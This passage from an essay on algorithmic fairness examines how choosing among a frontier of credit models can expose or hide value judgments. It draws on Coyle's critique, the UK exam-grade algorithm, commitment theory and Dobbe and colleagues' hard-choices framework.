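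In her Brookings article *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle argues that automating decisions could undo political compromises. People may disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation and still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can set the terms of an emergency loan scheme without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back. Automating these decisions would require specifying an objective, and the compromise might collapse once its supporters saw that they wanted different things.

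Coyle's main example also shows the danger of leaving aims unstated. When the pandemic stopped school exams in the UK, the authorities used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. It gave most weight to each school's past results, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. It left out small classes, which spared many pupils at private schools. The government had wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not announced that aim beforehand. Coyle thinks that if it had, statisticians might have warned it. After a few days of protest, the government abandoned the algorithm's results and used the teachers' predictions.

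Vagueness only postponed the conflict until pupils had lost their university places. We cannot know whether an open debate would have produced a better policy, since the two aims conflicted, but it would have given the people who stood to lose time to object.

A frontier may also leave more room for compromise than Coyle's argument suggests. Suppose three members of the credit committee favour C. One has a trade-off weight of 0.8, another wants a cap of 5 points because of the legal risk, and the third believes that the repayment records understate how reliable women are. They agree on a model without agreeing on a principle, as Sunstein recommends. If the developers had needed a single weight before training, the three would have had to argue about it first. A set of models can therefore preserve some useful vagueness that a single objective would remove.

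However, if the members never shared a weight, outsiders cannot hold them to one at the next review. The members should record their separate reasons rather than invent a common one to make the decision look tidier.

Coyle doubts that openness about objectives can resolve political conflict where people distrust the institution, as some communities distrust the police. She would restore trust in the institution before giving decisions to machines. That makes sense for a police force with a record of abuse, but it is less helpful as a general rule, because people may need to see how an institution makes its choices before they can trust it.

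### Commitment and politics

Philosophers have proposed two main remedies for choices the frontier leaves open. One is commitment, which Goodman recommends, following Chang. If the committee still finds B and C on a par after careful thought, it can commit to a smaller gap and choose C. The commitment also gives it a reason to act consistently next year.

Committing to an option is a good alternative to drifting, but Chang's theory does not establish who is entitled to commit. It fits a person choosing a career, who will live with the result. The committee is choosing for thousands of applicants, and a woman the bank refuses under B has no obvious reason to accept the members' commitment to accuracy as a justification.

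Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) start from this difficulty in their later article, *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*. They apply Chang's idea to groups of people with different interests and unequal power, which makes a hard choice a political one. They argue that developers should give the people affected ways to object throughout the system's development, instead of choosing on their behalf. Developers should also commit publicly to what the system is for and how it will work. If no agreement emerges, not building the system should remain an option.

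The table applies the four parts of their framework to the bank.

| Part of the work | Dilemma | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the system is for | Including more people or reaching a workable decision | Do rejected applicants help to set the requirements? |
| Choosing what the model represents | Leaving something out or representing it badly | Should the model use an applicant's career breaks? |
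| Setting and testing the objectives | Meeting the specification or working well in practice | Does C's 5-point gap stay at 5 points in the branches? |
| Putting the system to use | Leaving or staying to object | Can applicants challenge the model, or only go to another lender? |

People invited to choose among seven models join only at the third row, after others have decided the purpose and the inputs. Dobbe and colleagues describe the work as a cycle, so an objection at any point can reopen an earlier decision. Their cycle is closer to Edenhofer and Kowarsch's mapmaking than to Kearns's handover.

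They acknowledge that their framework is conceptual, and they do not test whether it leads to fairer systems or wider agreement. It also gives limited help when people still disagree after having their say. People can decide not to build a new face scanner, but if a bank that already lends rejects all seven models, it keeps deciding the way it does now, which may be worse.

Sahlgren and Laitinen think the two remedies are compatible, because a group can commit to an option much as a person can. A fair process could establish who may decide, and those people could then commit to an option. They also think fairness itself may favour one answer, so they want people to keep testing fairness measures and building new ones.

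### Conditions for an open choice

These arguments imply that a list of models is more likely to expose a value judgment than to hide it if people can challenge the list's assumptions, a named decision-maker has the authority to choose and gives reasons for the choice, and somebody can reopen the decision.

The need to challenge assumptions has the most evidence. Studies described earlier found that changing the performance measure, fairness standard or set of permitted rules could change which models were on the frontier. A person who can't question these choices is therefore missing a large part of the decision. There is much less evidence that people will challenge these choices when they can. Upstart's monitor did, but it was a law firm with access to the model, and few rejected applicants have the time or data to do the same.

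The evidence about who should have authority over the choice is weaker. Upstart's critics could publish an alternative but could not require the company to adopt it. The Rekognition dispute shows how easily a developer and a user can each blame the other for a setting. Both cases support naming in advance who will make the choice, but they don't show that doing so leads to better choices. Publishing the name also gives applicants no power unless they can appeal to somebody.

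The case for giving reasons rests mainly on argument. If the committee states its reasons, a court, a regulator or an applicant can test them against the rejected models. But the psychological research that Kleinberg and colleagues cite suggests that people are often wrong about why they chose something. The stated reasons are therefore more useful as public commitments than as evidence of what the committee was thinking.

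Some evidence supports revisiting the choice, because the facts behind it can change. In the experiment by Upstart's monitor, nearly all of the fairer model's disadvantage disappeared on later loans. A lender that had permanently rejected the model after the first test would have missed this. The UK government's reversal on exam grades also shows that an institution can undo an automated decision within days, although universities had already started allocating places by then.

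None of these cases compares organisations that received a frontier with similar ones that received a single model. Researchers could test the difference directly by giving some lending committees the full set of models and others only the developers' favourite, then checking how well members could say what they had given up and whether outsiders could find grounds to object. Without such a test, the claim that a set of models makes value judgments more visible is plausible but unproven.
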